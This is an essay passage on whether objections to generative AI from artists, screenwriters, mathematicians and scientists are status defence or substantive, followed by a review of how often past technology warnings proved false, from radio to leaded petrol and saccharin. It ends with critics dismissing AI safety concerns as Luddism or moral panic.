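A family living beside a data centre can complain about the noise whether or not AI threatens anyone's career. An illustrator or mathematician who objects to AI in her own field may soon lose both income and status to it. But she is also one of the few people who know the field well enough to notice harms that outsiders would miss.

### The gatekeeper charge

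Some people accuse artists and musicians who resist AI of gatekeeping, that is, of trying to exclude people who can now do the work without the years of learning it took them. History gives the charge some support. In 1982, for instance, Britain's Musicians' Union had a motion to ban synthesisers. Woodbridge and O'Hare (2026), in *Dream Machine*, compare about twenty creative technologies that arrived between 1839 and 2022 and find that working artists repeatedly begin by dismissing the new tool as a toy. Then somebody condemns it as immoral, the artists realise that it could end their careers, and unions and lawyers get involved. But Woodbridge and O'Hare don't conclude that the artists were wrong, and they say technology companies have used that argument dishonestly for two decades.

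John Philip Sousa, the most popular American bandleader of his time, attacked the phonograph in 1906. He predicted that people would stop singing and asked whether the "national chest" would shrink. He was also lobbying for what became the Copyright Act of 1909, so part of his complaint was about money. His worry about chests was silly, but it was easy to check whether record companies were paying composers.

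Some critics were not protecting a craft of their own. Crooning was a soft style of singing that depended on the microphone, and in 1932 Cardinal O'Connell of Boston called it "a degenerate form of singing". He was not competing with crooners for work, so his attack is poor evidence about musicians' motives.

Generative music models also differ from synthesisers in a way that matters to musicians. A synthesiser makes its sounds electronically, so no musician can say that their playing went into it, but developers train the models on existing recordings. In this respect the models are more like samplers, which copy pieces of recordings, though a finished track need not contain a recognisable piece of anyone's work. After the rapper Biz Markie sampled a Gilbert O'Sullivan song, a music publisher sued, and in 1991 an American court ruled against the sampling in an opinion that began "Thou shalt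 not steal". The dispute was about permission, and O'Sullivan's opinion of samplers would not have changed it.

### Consent, pay and fraud

Permission was also the main issue when the British government consulted the public on copyright and AI. It received 11,514 responses. Of the 10,112 submitted through its online portal, 88 percent supported requiring AI companies to get a licence in every case, and 3 percent supported the government's preferred scheme, under which owners would have to opt out. Because people chose whether to respond, these figures show what the objectors asked for but not what British artists think in general. A licence would let a musician's recordings train a machine that competes with him, so asking for licensing doesn't look like gatekeeping. But he could also refuse to grant a licence, so some of those who asked for licensing may have hoped to keep the machine out.

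Adobe, which sells AI tools, surveyed 16,000 people who make creative work in eight countries and reported that 86 percent used generative AI. Woodbridge and O'Hare think that this figure and the 88 percent are both true. The two figures come from different groups of people, so they don't show how many artists both use AI and want licensing. Still, creative workers as a group don't seem to want to shut the technology out. Neither percentage measures status. A survey could do that by asking artists how much respect their work gets, then comparing those who feel they have lost respect with those who earn the same but don't.

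A single complaint can contain both substantive and status-driven objections. In September 2025 a company called Particle6 presented a synthetic actress, Tilly Norwood, at the Zurich Film Festival and said that talent agencies were discussing whether to represent her. The American actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, replied that she was "not an actor" but the product of a program "trained on the work of countless professional performers". If Particle6 had paid the performers, the union could no longer have complained about unpaid training, but it could still have denied that Norwood was an actor. That denial sounds like a defence of a title, but it could equally be a defence of jobs, since human actors lose any part that goes to Norwood.

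James Cameron, the film director, said the idea of AI making up a performance from a text prompt was "horrifying to me". He is on the board of Stability AI, an AI company, and has spent decades building digital tools for film. He objects only to AI that replaces the actor. His objection is useful evidence because his financial interest favors AI, although as a celebrated director he also has status tied to the older way of making films.

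The complaint about fraud is the easiest to check. In April 2026 the streaming service Deezer was receiving about 75,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, or 44 percent of its new music, according to figures that Woodbridge and O'Hare collected. The previous November it was about 50,000 a day. These tracks get only 1 to 3 percent of plays, but up to 85 percent of those plays in 2025 were fraudulent. Streaming services generally divide money according to plays, so fake plays take money from real musicians unless the service catches them. At Deezer's rates, fraudulent plays of AI tracks were at most about 2.6 percent of all plays. The harm is real but so far small, and musicians who object to it are objecting more to the fraud than to the technology.

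Bandcamp, an online shop that many independent musicians use, banned AI music outright in January 2026. Taken literally, the ban excludes even a musician who generates songs with a model trained only on her own recordings, so consent can't be the only reason for it. The other reason could be practical rather than about status, because refusing all such music is much easier for a shop than finding out how somebody made each track.

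### What Hollywood's writers accepted

The Writers Guild of America, the union of Hollywood screenwriters, went on strike in 2023. Its agreement with the studios that year is a good record of which uses of AI the writers refused and which they would tolerate.

The writers won limits on how studios use AI, but not a general ban. A studio may give a writer an AI-generated draft to work from, but must say that AI produced it. The draft doesn't count as literary material, so the studio can't use it to reduce the writer's credit or rights. A writer may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio can't require it. The two sides left open whether studios could train AI on writers' scripts, and the guild kept the right to argue that they could not.

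The rule about credit addresses a concern about livelihood, because credit in Hollywood affects pay as well as prestige. A writer usually earns more for an original script than for a rewrite, and credited writers receive further payments when a film or programme is reused. Without the rule, a studio could have used AI to generate a bad draft in minutes and hired a writer at the lower rate to fix it.

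The writers kept the choice of whether to use AI for themselves. If they had mainly wanted to protect the prestige of unaided writing, they would probably have tried to stop one another from using it. Printers similarly accepted the linotype once their own members ran it, but they had also kept women off the machine, whereas the writers' terms on AI don't exclude any group from writing. SAG-AFTRA's 2023 agreement likewise allows studios to make digital replicas of actors, under rules on consent and pay.

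### Understanding and credit in mathematics

Freelance artists who object to AI may be unable to separate the threat to their status from the threat to their income. The most senior mathematicians are unlikely to lose their jobs to AI soon, so with them, as with Hofstadter's prosperous reformers, it is easier to set income aside and ask whether they are defending their status or something else.

Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues (2026) set out what they thought AI threatened in their field in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, which has more than 2,600 signatories. It recommends that credit and responsibility "should not be given to automated systems", that mathematicians disclose their use of AI, that authors find and cite the human work behind a result, and that nobody train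 AI on mathematicians' work without consent.

The declaration came out in June 2026. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the company began training a new model on 28 August, and by 21 September the model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and more than 100 other long-standing problems. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration of their own. Tao (2026) gives the text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* and says it grew out of a week of discussions.

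The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but argue that a solution is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, solving a famous problem reliably meant that somebody had a new idea. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the idea until it could go into a textbook. If AI companies announce solutions faster than anyone can absorb them, a solution is no longer evidence that anybody understands more.

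In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) argues that a lack of understanding would hurt everyone who uses mathematics, not only the mathematicians who object to AI. People can't just ask for the answers they need, because without understanding they don't know what to ask. Researchers could look for this harm by checking whether anyone can explain the new proofs and whether later work uses their methods. That will take years, so for now the harm is mostly a prediction.

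In 1972 Daniel Gorenstein announced a programme to classify the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. He declared it finished in 1983, though one difficult case took two more decades. Calegari (2026) says in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it* that this success reduced interest in the subject, even though rich questions remained. This supports the medallists' fear that solving the famous problems can drive people away from a field, and shows that it can happen without AI.

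Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, cites the same classification in arguing against the medallists. Its proof runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb, so mathematicians already accept results that only a community understands. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he predicts that the medallists' objections "will not age well". A prediction about who will win doesn't show who is right, but his point about the classification is good. Communities can learn to understand long proofs, though it is unclear whether they can understand hundreds at once.

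In *The Mathematicians are struggling*, the economist Gans (2026) compares the medallists' worry with the loss of browsing library shelves. People who browsed often found something better than the book they had come for, but they gave it up when they could search online. Nobody knows what they would have found if they had kept browsing, so the comparison is less reassuring than it may seem.

Suppose an AI company published every proof with an explanation clear enough to teach from. That would answer most of the argument about understanding, but the argument about credit would remain if the company didn't cite the people whose ideas the model had combined. That objection is substantive, because anyone who knows the literature can check the citations, and a young mathematician whose work isn't cited can miss out on a job.

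If the company cited everybody and never named a machine as an author, but its proofs were unreadable, it would have answered the argument about credit. Nearly everything in the medallists' declaration would still apply, because only one of its paragraphs has much to do with attribution.

Some signatories of the Leiden Declaration also treat the two arguments separately. In a comment recorded with his signature, Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney strongly supports human understanding but says it is "already (!) unrealistic" to allow only human authors.

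The case for crediting only humans depends partly on the need for someone to answer for mistakes. Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* reports that the drafters worried that AI makes errors that are hard to spot. Computer checking now removes much of that worry for the proofs it covers, though people still have to confirm that the computer checked the right statement. If a company cited every source and accepted responsibility for every error, there would be little practical reason to deny its model credit. Someone who still objected might be defending the exclusivity of mathematics, or might think that prizes and jobs should go to people because a model has no use for them.

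Better explanations and proper credit would not give students back their unsolved problems. The medallists say they often set problems mainly to develop students' skills. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, describes how working on a problem can do this. When he was about eleven, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes. He wrote down the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those, and noticed that the second list rose in equal steps. He didn't prove the theorem, but he understood such sequences much better when he later met them in class.

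Euler had proved the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier, so a student can learn from a problem that has already been solved. But Gowers didn't know about Euler's proof. A child today can ask a chatbot for the answer and may then stop working on the problem.

### Medallists who did not sign

After OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical papers on 6 October, Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the 25 medallists, wrote that the company claimed to have proved every major open problem he had ever mentioned in public. He had expected a few of these proofs. "Not all at once. Not with such nonchalance," he wrote, in a passage Calegari quotes. The word "nonchalance" suggests he was hurt in a way that better explanations would not fix. But he had also lost the questions he had worked on for years, which is different from losing rank.

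Gowers did not sign the declaration, although he also has a Fields Medal and had as much standing as the signatories. This is evidence against the view that a threat to rank explains the declaration. He also had a research programme to lose. His group in Cambridge tries to get computers to prove theorems by studying how people do it, and he says that AI has removed one of the main reasons for its work. He agreed that mathematics faces a crisis, but he declined to sign because the declaration seemed to make understanding the correct goal for everyone. Some mathematicians, including him, care at least as much about solving problems.

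Jacob Tsimerman, who won the medal in 2026, didn't sign either. According to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), he most loves solving hard problems and being the first to do so. A machine that solves them first threatens that pleasure more directly than it threatens a love of understanding, so if the declaration were about losing priority, he should have been among the first to sign. Two people are a very small sample, and both may have had other reasons for not signing. But their cases make it difficult to infer a signatory's motive from his rank, just as Thelen could not tell Wisconsin's progressives from its conservatives by their backgrounds.

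Mathematicians cared about understanding before machines began to beat them at proofs. In an essay 25 years ago, Gowers described mathematicians who put understanding first. In June, before the Navier–Stokes result, Harris (2026) called understanding the field's primary goal in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*. A sceptic might still doubt their motives, because academic credit did go mainly to proofs, and Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, now proposes giving similar credit for "motivated explanations", which people may still write better than machines. The suspicion would be much stronger if AI came to write better explanations too and mathematicians then decided that the point of mathematics was something else.

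The medallists received more than 7,000 signatures of support within a week, but a signature doesn't reveal the signer's motive. Neither do the more than 600 replies that AGMAI, an independent advisory group, received when it asked mathematicians how AI companies should release results. Researchers could learn more about motives from an experiment in which they showed mathematicians an AI proof, varying at random whether it came with a clear explanation and whether a person or a machine got the credit. If the credit changed their opinion of the proof and the explanation didn't, that would suggest a concern with status. The researchers would also need to include mathematicians from fields that AI had barely affected, to see whether those with more to lose reacted differently.

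Mathematicians' demands are also evidence of what they care about. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (AGMAI, 2026) asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models, which other scientists can't use. A company could perhaps meet the concern behind this request by opening its models. Mathematicians could then choose the questions, which would help both their understanding and their standing.

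The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) calls the release "a demonstration of power" and urges mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. It also objects that mathematicians never asked for this work. Residents of Saline Township similarly objected to having no say, as well as to the data centre itself. The association's objection is weak on its own, because nobody needs permission to prove a theorem. It is stronger when combined with evidence that the release was careless. Calegari calls the papers "atrociously written" and says that a few are wrong, although he also thinks some of the ideas are tremendous.

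Other mathematicians want to change their own profession instead. Calegari thinks they have far more control over hiring and training than over trillion-dollar companies. In Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), 32 mathematicians recommend new academic incentives and lasting partnerships with industry. Alper and colleagues ask mathematicians to welcome people who come to the field through AI and help them take part, which a trade guarding its exclusivity would hardly do. Unlike the Paris typesetters of 1849, who shut out other workers, these mathematicians mostly want to keep machines from getting credit and companies from taking control.

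### Scientists as commoners

Williams (2026) argues in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* that scientists who complain about AI are defending something bigger than their careers. Williams acknowledges that scientists generally have high status, as the Luddites did, and compares scientists with English villagers who lost their grazing rights when landowners enclosed the commons.

For scientists, the commons is the published literature. Researchers add to it without working for a single firm or selling each result, and everyone can use what the others have found. Williams argues that this arrangement can fail if people take from the commons for private gain or fill it with bad work. Journals have reviewers to guard against bad work.

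Williams accuses AI companies of theft on a huge scale. They train their models on the literature and hope for trillions of dollars in revenue, but so far they have paid the people who wrote it a few billion at most, mainly through a $1.5 billion settlement with book authors.

The comparison with land is weak here, because a villager could not graze his cow on a fenced field, whereas a scientist can still read a paper after a company has trained a model on it. Williams accepts that, in a narrow sense, the existing commons is untouched, and that AI contributes new results, especially in mathematics. The remaining complaint, about who should profit, is reasonable, but it depends on what people think is fair as well as on what anyone can measure.

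The problem of bad work is easier to check, and it affects people with no academic career to protect. Williams cites an estimate that publishers put out more than 10,000 untrustworthy biomedical articles in 2025. A doctor who relies on one of them may harm a patient. Volunteers who maintain free software also receive large numbers of poor AI-written contributions. Wikipedia, whose editors earn neither pay nor academic rank, has prohibited nearly all contributions written with the help of language models.

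A rule like Wikipedia's has a practical basis, even though it also excludes good contributions and so could look like gatekeeping. Somebody can now generate in seconds an article that takes a volunteer an hour to check, and the volunteer can't know whether it is any good without checking. If a reliable program did the checking and editors still refused the good articles, it would be fair to suspect that they were protecting their own position.

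## How often past warnings about technology were wrong

John Philip Sousa's fear that the phonograph would shrink the nation's chests now looks absurd, and so do many other old warnings about technology. Some argue that people have always feared new technology and that these fears were mostly unfounded, so today's fears probably are too. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* (2026) makes a cautious version of this argument, suggesting that some present concerns about AI may fade as people get used to the technology, as concerns about portable cameras did.

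The conclusion holds only if AI is like those earlier technologies, which is a separate question. The two premises about the past are also less certain than they seem.

### Writing, novels, radio and television

Lists of past fears often begin with Socrates, who said that writing would "create forgetfulness in the learners' souls" because people would stop using their memories. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, a study of such complaints, adds a sixteenth-century protest that printing bombarded people with information. In the eighteenth century, critics worried that novels were addictive and made readers immoral. *Social media and moral panics* mentions fears about penny dreadfuls (cheap Victorian crime and horror stories), pinball machines, comic books and "video nasties" (violent films on videotape).

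People once feared radio too, though hardly anyone does now. According to *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020), Americans owned 6,000 radios in 1922 and 44 million in 1940. In 1941, the paediatrician Mary Preston published a study of hundreds of children aged 6 to 16. She concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films, which many consumed "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink". She found that the heavier users were more nervous and slept and ate worse. Orben remarks that many parents today would be delighted if their children put down their phones and listened to a radio play.

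Orben, a psychologist, thinks these episodes follow a cycle with four stages:

1. A technology spreads, especially among children, and people blame it for something that already worries them, such as teenage violence.
2. Politicians win publicity by taking a stand, but leave scientists to find the solution.
3. Researchers start almost from nothing, because they have no general theory to carry over from the last technology. They first ask whether the new one harms children in general, and only later which children and which uses.
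4. Before they have answers good enough to guide policy, a newer technology arrives and the worry moves on to it.

On this account, people stop fearing a technology without anyone having shown that it is harmless. Preston's nervous children may have been nervous for other reasons, or may have listened more because they were nervous, but parents stopped worrying about radio because they started worrying about television. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* reports that people with personal experience of a technology are less likely to believe it corrupts the young. That could be because experience corrected a mistaken fear, or because they got used to a real harm.

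Some evidence supported a few of the warnings. An American task force called television violence a major contributor to violent behaviour, although an important earlier study had found that television did not make children more aggressive. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency, and his work helped bring about legal restrictions on them. Teenage aggression remained a serious problem afterwards, which suggests that comics were not a main cause, though another cause could have worsened at the same time.

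Socrates may have been right that writing weakens memory. People who can write things down probably do memorise less, but few would give up writing to improve their memories. A fear like his can be correct and still be a poor reason to reject a technology, so it is misleading to call it unfounded.

Orben's examples are also nearly all media that children use in their free time. She doesn't discuss factory chemicals or drugs, and she doesn't claim that technology is generally safe. She expects someone to eventually invent a seriously harmful technology, and wants research to be fast enough to catch it. The history of radio doesn't show how an iPad affects a four-year-old, but Orben's account still reassures people. An interviewer for *Technology Panic Attacks, From Radio to Social Media, With Amy Orben* (2020), a podcast from the technology think tank ITIF, told her that hearing about the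 cycle "made me feel a lot better about my own kids' screen time".

A list of past fears is a poor test of whether people have *always* feared new technology, because it leaves out the inventions that nobody minded. Any technology with millions of users will have a few critics, so finding one critic of each proves little. Widespread alarm is less common. In many places, for example, farmers used threshing machines for decades before labourers opposed them collectively. A proper test would take all the important inventions of a period and count how many caused widespread alarm.

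### What makes a fear a moral panic

People who dismiss a fear often call it a moral panic. The sociologist Stanley Cohen made the term famous in 1972 with a study of how Britain had reacted to seaside fights between two groups of young people, the Mods and the Rockers. Critcher (2008), in *Moral Panic Analysis*, sets out Cohen's account and a later American one by Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda, who required five things of a moral panic:

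- **Concern:** people are more worried than before about some group's behaviour.
- **Hostility:** they treat the group as an enemy of respectable society.
- **Consensus:** a good part of society agrees that the threat is real and serious.
- **Disproportionality:** the worry is greater than the actual harm would justify.
- **Volatility:** it flares up suddenly and dies down again.

Goode and Ben-Yehuda wrote that the concept of moral panic "rests on disproportionality". People therefore need to know roughly how large a harm is before they can properly call the fear of it a moral panic, so using the label as evidence that the harm is small is circular.

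Sometimes the harm can be counted. In the early 1980s American campaigners claimed that 1.5 million children went missing every year, and from 1985 the media attacked the credibility of such claims. Future harm is much harder to measure. Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, points out that disputes about whether a reaction is proportionate tend to last because people disagree about the size of a potential threat as well as what has already happened. Outsiders, usually sceptics, apply the label "moral panic" to people who would reject it. Garland gives the example of Philip Jenkins, who had spent a decade arguing that various social menaces were exaggerated. Jenkins set out to show the same about child pornography on the internet, but his research convinced him that the problem was real and neglected.

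Some sociologists go further and attribute the panic to a deeper anxiety, often about a threat to somebody's status or way of life. Garland cites Paul Rock's complaint that they frequently fail to show that these anxieties exist or that they caused the outcry. Hofstadter's critics made much the same complaint about his claim that anxiety over status drove the Progressives.

Even a genuine moral panic can involve a real problem. Critcher finds that cases range from almost total fabrication to the distortion of a major problem. Most concern people, such as drug users, muggers or immigrants, and only a few concern technologies. Garland separates moral panics, which are about threats to a group's values, from fears about material hazards such as nuclear accidents. The campaign against comic books fits the idea of a moral panic well, but a worry that a chemical will poison people does not, because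 such a worry doesn't require a hated group and can be tested in a laboratory.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) collects case studies of hazards about which warnings were right and governments did too little. It concludes that governments ignored even "loud and late" warnings. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of the opposite mistake, in which a government acted on a warning that turned out to be false, but received none that they thought suitable.

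Hansen and Tickner tried to fill that gap in the second volume, in 2013, with *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They searched the literature and interviewed experts for cases that somebody had called a false alarm or over-regulation, and found 88, most of them in a few books by critics of regulation. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on the warning and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67 percent, that the suspected risk did not exist. For that evidence they looked first at reviews by international scientific bodies, then at reviews by national bodies, then at journal articles.

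Their list of cases adds up as follows:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

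The four false alarms were about saccharin, irradiated food, swine flu and a disease of maize. The last two were fears of a disease, not of a technology.

Surprisingly few of the cases held up as false alarms, given that most came from the critics' own lists. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced, but their rules made false alarms hard to find. A case usually didn't count as false if scientific bodies disagreed about it, and a risk could count as real even if it was much smaller than people had feared. Acid rain, for example, counted as a real risk because it damaged some sensitive forests, mainly high-altitude spruce and fir in the eastern United States. A prediction that it would kill America's forests would still have greatly overstated the harm.

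In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) makes a stronger objection to the original version of the study, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). He says it called highly uncertain risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, he says it treated an assumption that children swallowed contaminated soil as evidence that the feared risks of dioxin, a toxic chemical, were real. If Cox is right, some of the 28 belong among the uncertain cases, which could also include false alarms. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently.

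The requirement that regulators acted makes sense in a study of regulation, but it excludes false alarms that did harm in other ways. Large studies found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, but fear of one led fewer British parents to vaccinate their children. The case doesn't count because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. The requirement also means the study shows little about warnings in general. Regulators are slow and usually want evidence before they act, so many of the weakest warnings are never counted.

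### Leaded petrol and saccharin

A warning can turn out right or wrong for reasons nobody knew when it was made. Leaded petrol and saccharin are useful to compare because the warnings about both went beyond the evidence.

Tetraethyl lead, an additive that stops engines from knocking, went on sale in American petrol in 1923. People in public health and the labour movement had already raised concerns, because lead was a well-known poison. *Clamped in a Straitjacket* (Needleman, 1997) describes an outbreak of psychosis at all three plants that made the additive, and some workers died in acute mania. The makers suspended sales in May 1925, and the Public Health Service called a conference.

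The critics had strong evidence that the additive could kill people who handled it in concentrated form. They had no studies of how small amounts in exhaust fumes would affect the public over many years, so they were extrapolating from a known poison. Some of their opponents hardly disputed the danger. The Cry Wolf Project quotes Emery Hayhurst, a scientist with links to industry, who said he could agree with one critic's point of view but feared that "human progress cannot go on under such restrictions". A colleague had earlier written to him that lead did not belong in the human body. It was fair for Hayhurst to consider whether caution would hold back progress, but his argument was not evidence that the fumes were safe.

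An official committee asked the Surgeon General to continue research on leaded petrol because the number of cars was growing so fast. Its report is reproduced with the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a conference* (1925). Sales of leaded petrol resumed in the meantime. Needleman writes in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (1998) that it took two years to put lead into petrol and sixty to get it out. By then it had damaged the health of large numbers of children.

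In 1977 the United States began to require a warning label for the artificial sweetener saccharin, after researchers found that it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists now generally agree that saccharin does not cause bladder cancer in people, because the process that causes it seems to be unique to rats. Hansen and Tickner say that regulators could not have known this at the time. The label was also accurate, since it said that saccharin caused cancer in laboratory animals.

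The evidence against lead was better because it came from the deaths of workers, while the evidence against saccharin came from rats. A careful person in 1925 therefore had more reason to worry about leaded petrol than a careful person in 1977 had to worry about saccharin. But neither could have been sure, and the history of radio would not have helped either of them. The mistake about saccharin put a warning label on a product that stayed on sale, while the mistake about lead left millions of people breathing it in for decades.

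### Warnings that people heeded

Some warnings look false later because people acted on them. Manufacturers add nitrites to bacon and other cured meats to prevent botulism, a rare but often fatal form of food poisoning. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites can react in the body to form nitrosamines, which cause cancer. The US Department of Agriculture decided against a ban, which might have brought botulism back. In 1978 it told producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C, or a similar compound, to block the reaction. Within a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon was free of measurable nitrosamines.

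Twenty years later two critics called the alarm over nitrites one of the "greatest unfounded health scares of recent times". By then cured meat contained about a fifth as much leftover nitrite as before, partly because producers had responded to the warning, so tests would have found less to worry about. The drop doesn't show how many cancers the change prevented, if any.

Another of the 88 alleged false alarms was ozone depletion, which a 1994 book had dismissed. Governments had begun to act in 1987 against CFCs, the chemicals responsible. The Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cites a United Nations estimate that this prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cases of cataracts. Nobody can identify the people who were spared, so nobody can point to them as proof that the warning was right.

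The same reasoning can excuse a bad prediction, because anyone who predicts a disaster that doesn't happen can say the warning prevented it. That claim needs independent evidence. For nitrites, inspectors could measure what was in the bacon. For swine flu, the evidence counts against the claim. In 1976 the virus infected twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey, and one died. Scientists thought it resembled the strain that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918–19, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people received the vaccine before officials suspended the programme because it seemed to cause Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December they had reports of 107 cases of the syndrome and six deaths.

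The swine flu epidemic never came, and the vaccine was not the reason, because the virus did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter, including places the American programme had not reached. There had also been signs that the danger was smaller than feared. When British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, four developed minor symptoms and two had none. Hansen and Tickner still think the decision to vaccinate was defensible, given how many people a real epidemic could have killed. But this false alarm led to deaths, unlike the one that put a warning label on a sweetener.

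### Two ways to count

Suppose 70 of 100 warnings about new technologies are correct, and governments act in time on 40 of those 70 and ignore the other 30.

| Warnings | Number | Does the harm happen? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, and governments act in time | 40 | No |
| Correct, but governments ignore them | 30 | Yes |
| Mistaken | 30 | No |

Two historians could study the same 100 warnings about technology and disagree about how many were false. One who counts a warning as correct only if the harm happened might find 70 false warnings. Another who counts a warning as correct if the harm would have happened had nobody acted might find 30. The second method gets closer to the truth but is much harder, because it requires estimating events that never took place.

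Hansen and Tickner's actual results can produce a similar reversal. They judged only 4 of the 88 cases, or about 5 percent, to be false alarms, which makes warnings sound almost always right. But they classed only 28, or 32 percent, as real risks, so a critic could say that more than two-thirds of the warnings were never shown to be right. Each side gets its figure by counting the unsettled cases in its own favor. If we use only the 32 cases classed as either real or false, the false-alarm rate is 12.5 percent. If we add the 11 alarms that regulators never acted on and assume they were all false, the rate rises to 35 percent.

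The choice of cases affects the false-alarm rate even more than the arithmetic does. The agency's first volume includes only neglected warnings that proved right, so its false-alarm rate is zero by design. Lists of panics have the opposite bias because they collect fears that now seem funny. They include novels and radio partly because people still have and like them. They seldom include leaded petrol, which people also feared, because that fear was justified and most drivers can no longer buy it.

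It is also unclear what counts as one warning. In his address against printing, De Strata was right about faulty editions but wrong about the ruin of the scribes. The address could be counted as one false alarm, one sound warning or several of each.

A fairer count would choose the warnings before looking at how they turned out. A researcher could, for example, take every warning about a new product in the medical journals of 1925, record each writer's evidence, and then find out what happened, including whether anyone acted. The sample would include warnings about leaded petrol as well as unfounded ones. The researcher could also check whether warnings based on injuries to people came true more often than those based on a general dislike of modern life, which would be more useful than a single error rate.

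## When AI safety concerns are called Luddism or panic

Critics have called AI safety concerns Luddism or panic. These concerns are warnings that advanced AI may cause large-scale harm through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Applying either label is quicker than counting how often similar warnings about technology came true, and few people who dismiss such warnings have done that count.

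The labels "Luddism" and "panic" both attribute a warning about AI to the state of mind of the person who gives it. If that explanation is right, the warnings should come mainly from people who are threatened by AI or know little about it.

### How "Luddite" became an insult

The machine-breakers chose Ned Ludd's name themselves and signed letters with it. Adam Cooper, a linguist quoted in Northeastern University's *What would Ned Ludd have to say about artificial intelligence?*, says "Luddite" has since changed from a label for one's own group to one for outsiders. According to Randall, no other popular protest has left behind an adjective for "blind and unthinking hostility" to technology. He calls this view of the Luddites "essentially a construct of Victorian industrial triumphalism".

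Brian Merchant puts the change earlier. In *Before AI skeptics, Luddites raged against the machine … literally* (DJangi, 2025), he says the government set out to make the Luddites look foolish, and that the insult stuck because they lost and the state influenced many newspapers. Both accounts could be true, since Victorian writers may have built on hostile reports from 1812. But not all newspapers took the government's side. The *Nottingham Review* had explained the knitters' complaints about bad stockings quite carefully.

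By the twenty-first century, "Luddite" could mean someone who can't use a new technology or someone who refuses to. Fortune (2023) gives the examples of a person who can't work out how to send emojis and a person who refuses to use a payment app. Neither example includes a claim that the technology is harmful. Someone who calls a critic a Luddite can therefore suggest that she is incompetent or ignorant without saying which of her claims is wrong, and Steven Vallas, a sociologist at Northeastern, calls the word a "cudgel".

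### Dismissals from 2015 to 2026

In December 2015 the think tank ITIF nominated ten candidates for its annual Luddite Award and invited the public to vote. ITIF (2016) announced in January that "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse" had won with 27 percent of the vote. This group included Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. Among the losing nominees were Ohio, for banning red-light cameras, and California's governor, for vetoing radio chips in driving licences. The award could cover such different nominees because ITIF (2015) defined neo-Luddites broadly, as people who want a world "largely free of risk, innovation, or uncontrolled change".

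Musk was an odd choice because, according to ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, the main award for 2014 had gone to state governments that stopped his company Tesla from selling cars directly to customers. ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, conceded that neither Musk nor Hawking was personally a Luddite, but complained that they gave "aid and comfort" to people who were, and that their alarm could discourage investment in AI.

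The last claim, that warnings would deprive AI of funding, is a forecast rather than a charge of fearfulness, and so far it has been inaccurate. Companies have since spent enormous sums on AI, including $15 billion on Oracle's campus in Port Washington. They might have spent even more without the warnings, but the field clearly did not lack money.

In *Can Computers Create Art?*, Hertzmann (2018), a researcher at Adobe, compared the fear of AI with *Frankenstein*. Mary Shelley wrote the novel after scientists had made dead frogs' muscles twitch with electricity, and readers now recognise its plot as preposterous. Hertzmann called the fear of AI "essentially the same irrational fear". He was more sympathetic to people who feared for their jobs, calling those fears "real and understandable".

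Hertzmann also had a technical reason for his view. The AI systems of 2018 had no autonomy outside the narrow tasks their developers had trained them for, so a machine escaping human control seemed only slightly more plausible than time travel. That was reasonable in 2018, but companies now sell AI agents that work on their own for hours, so anyone who repeats his conclusion needs a new argument for it.

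The investor Marc Andreessen wrote the fullest dismissal of AI safety concerns, a 7,000-word essay that his venture capital firm, a16z, published in June 2023. He wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, according to *Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (Shin, 2023). Andreessen argued that every important new technology, from electric lighting to the internet, had set off a moral panic, as AI now had. He acknowledged that a panic can inflate a legitimate concern. He suggested that some people were raising the alarm for money, but said that impugning their motives wasn't enough, and turned to the claim that AI would kill everyone.

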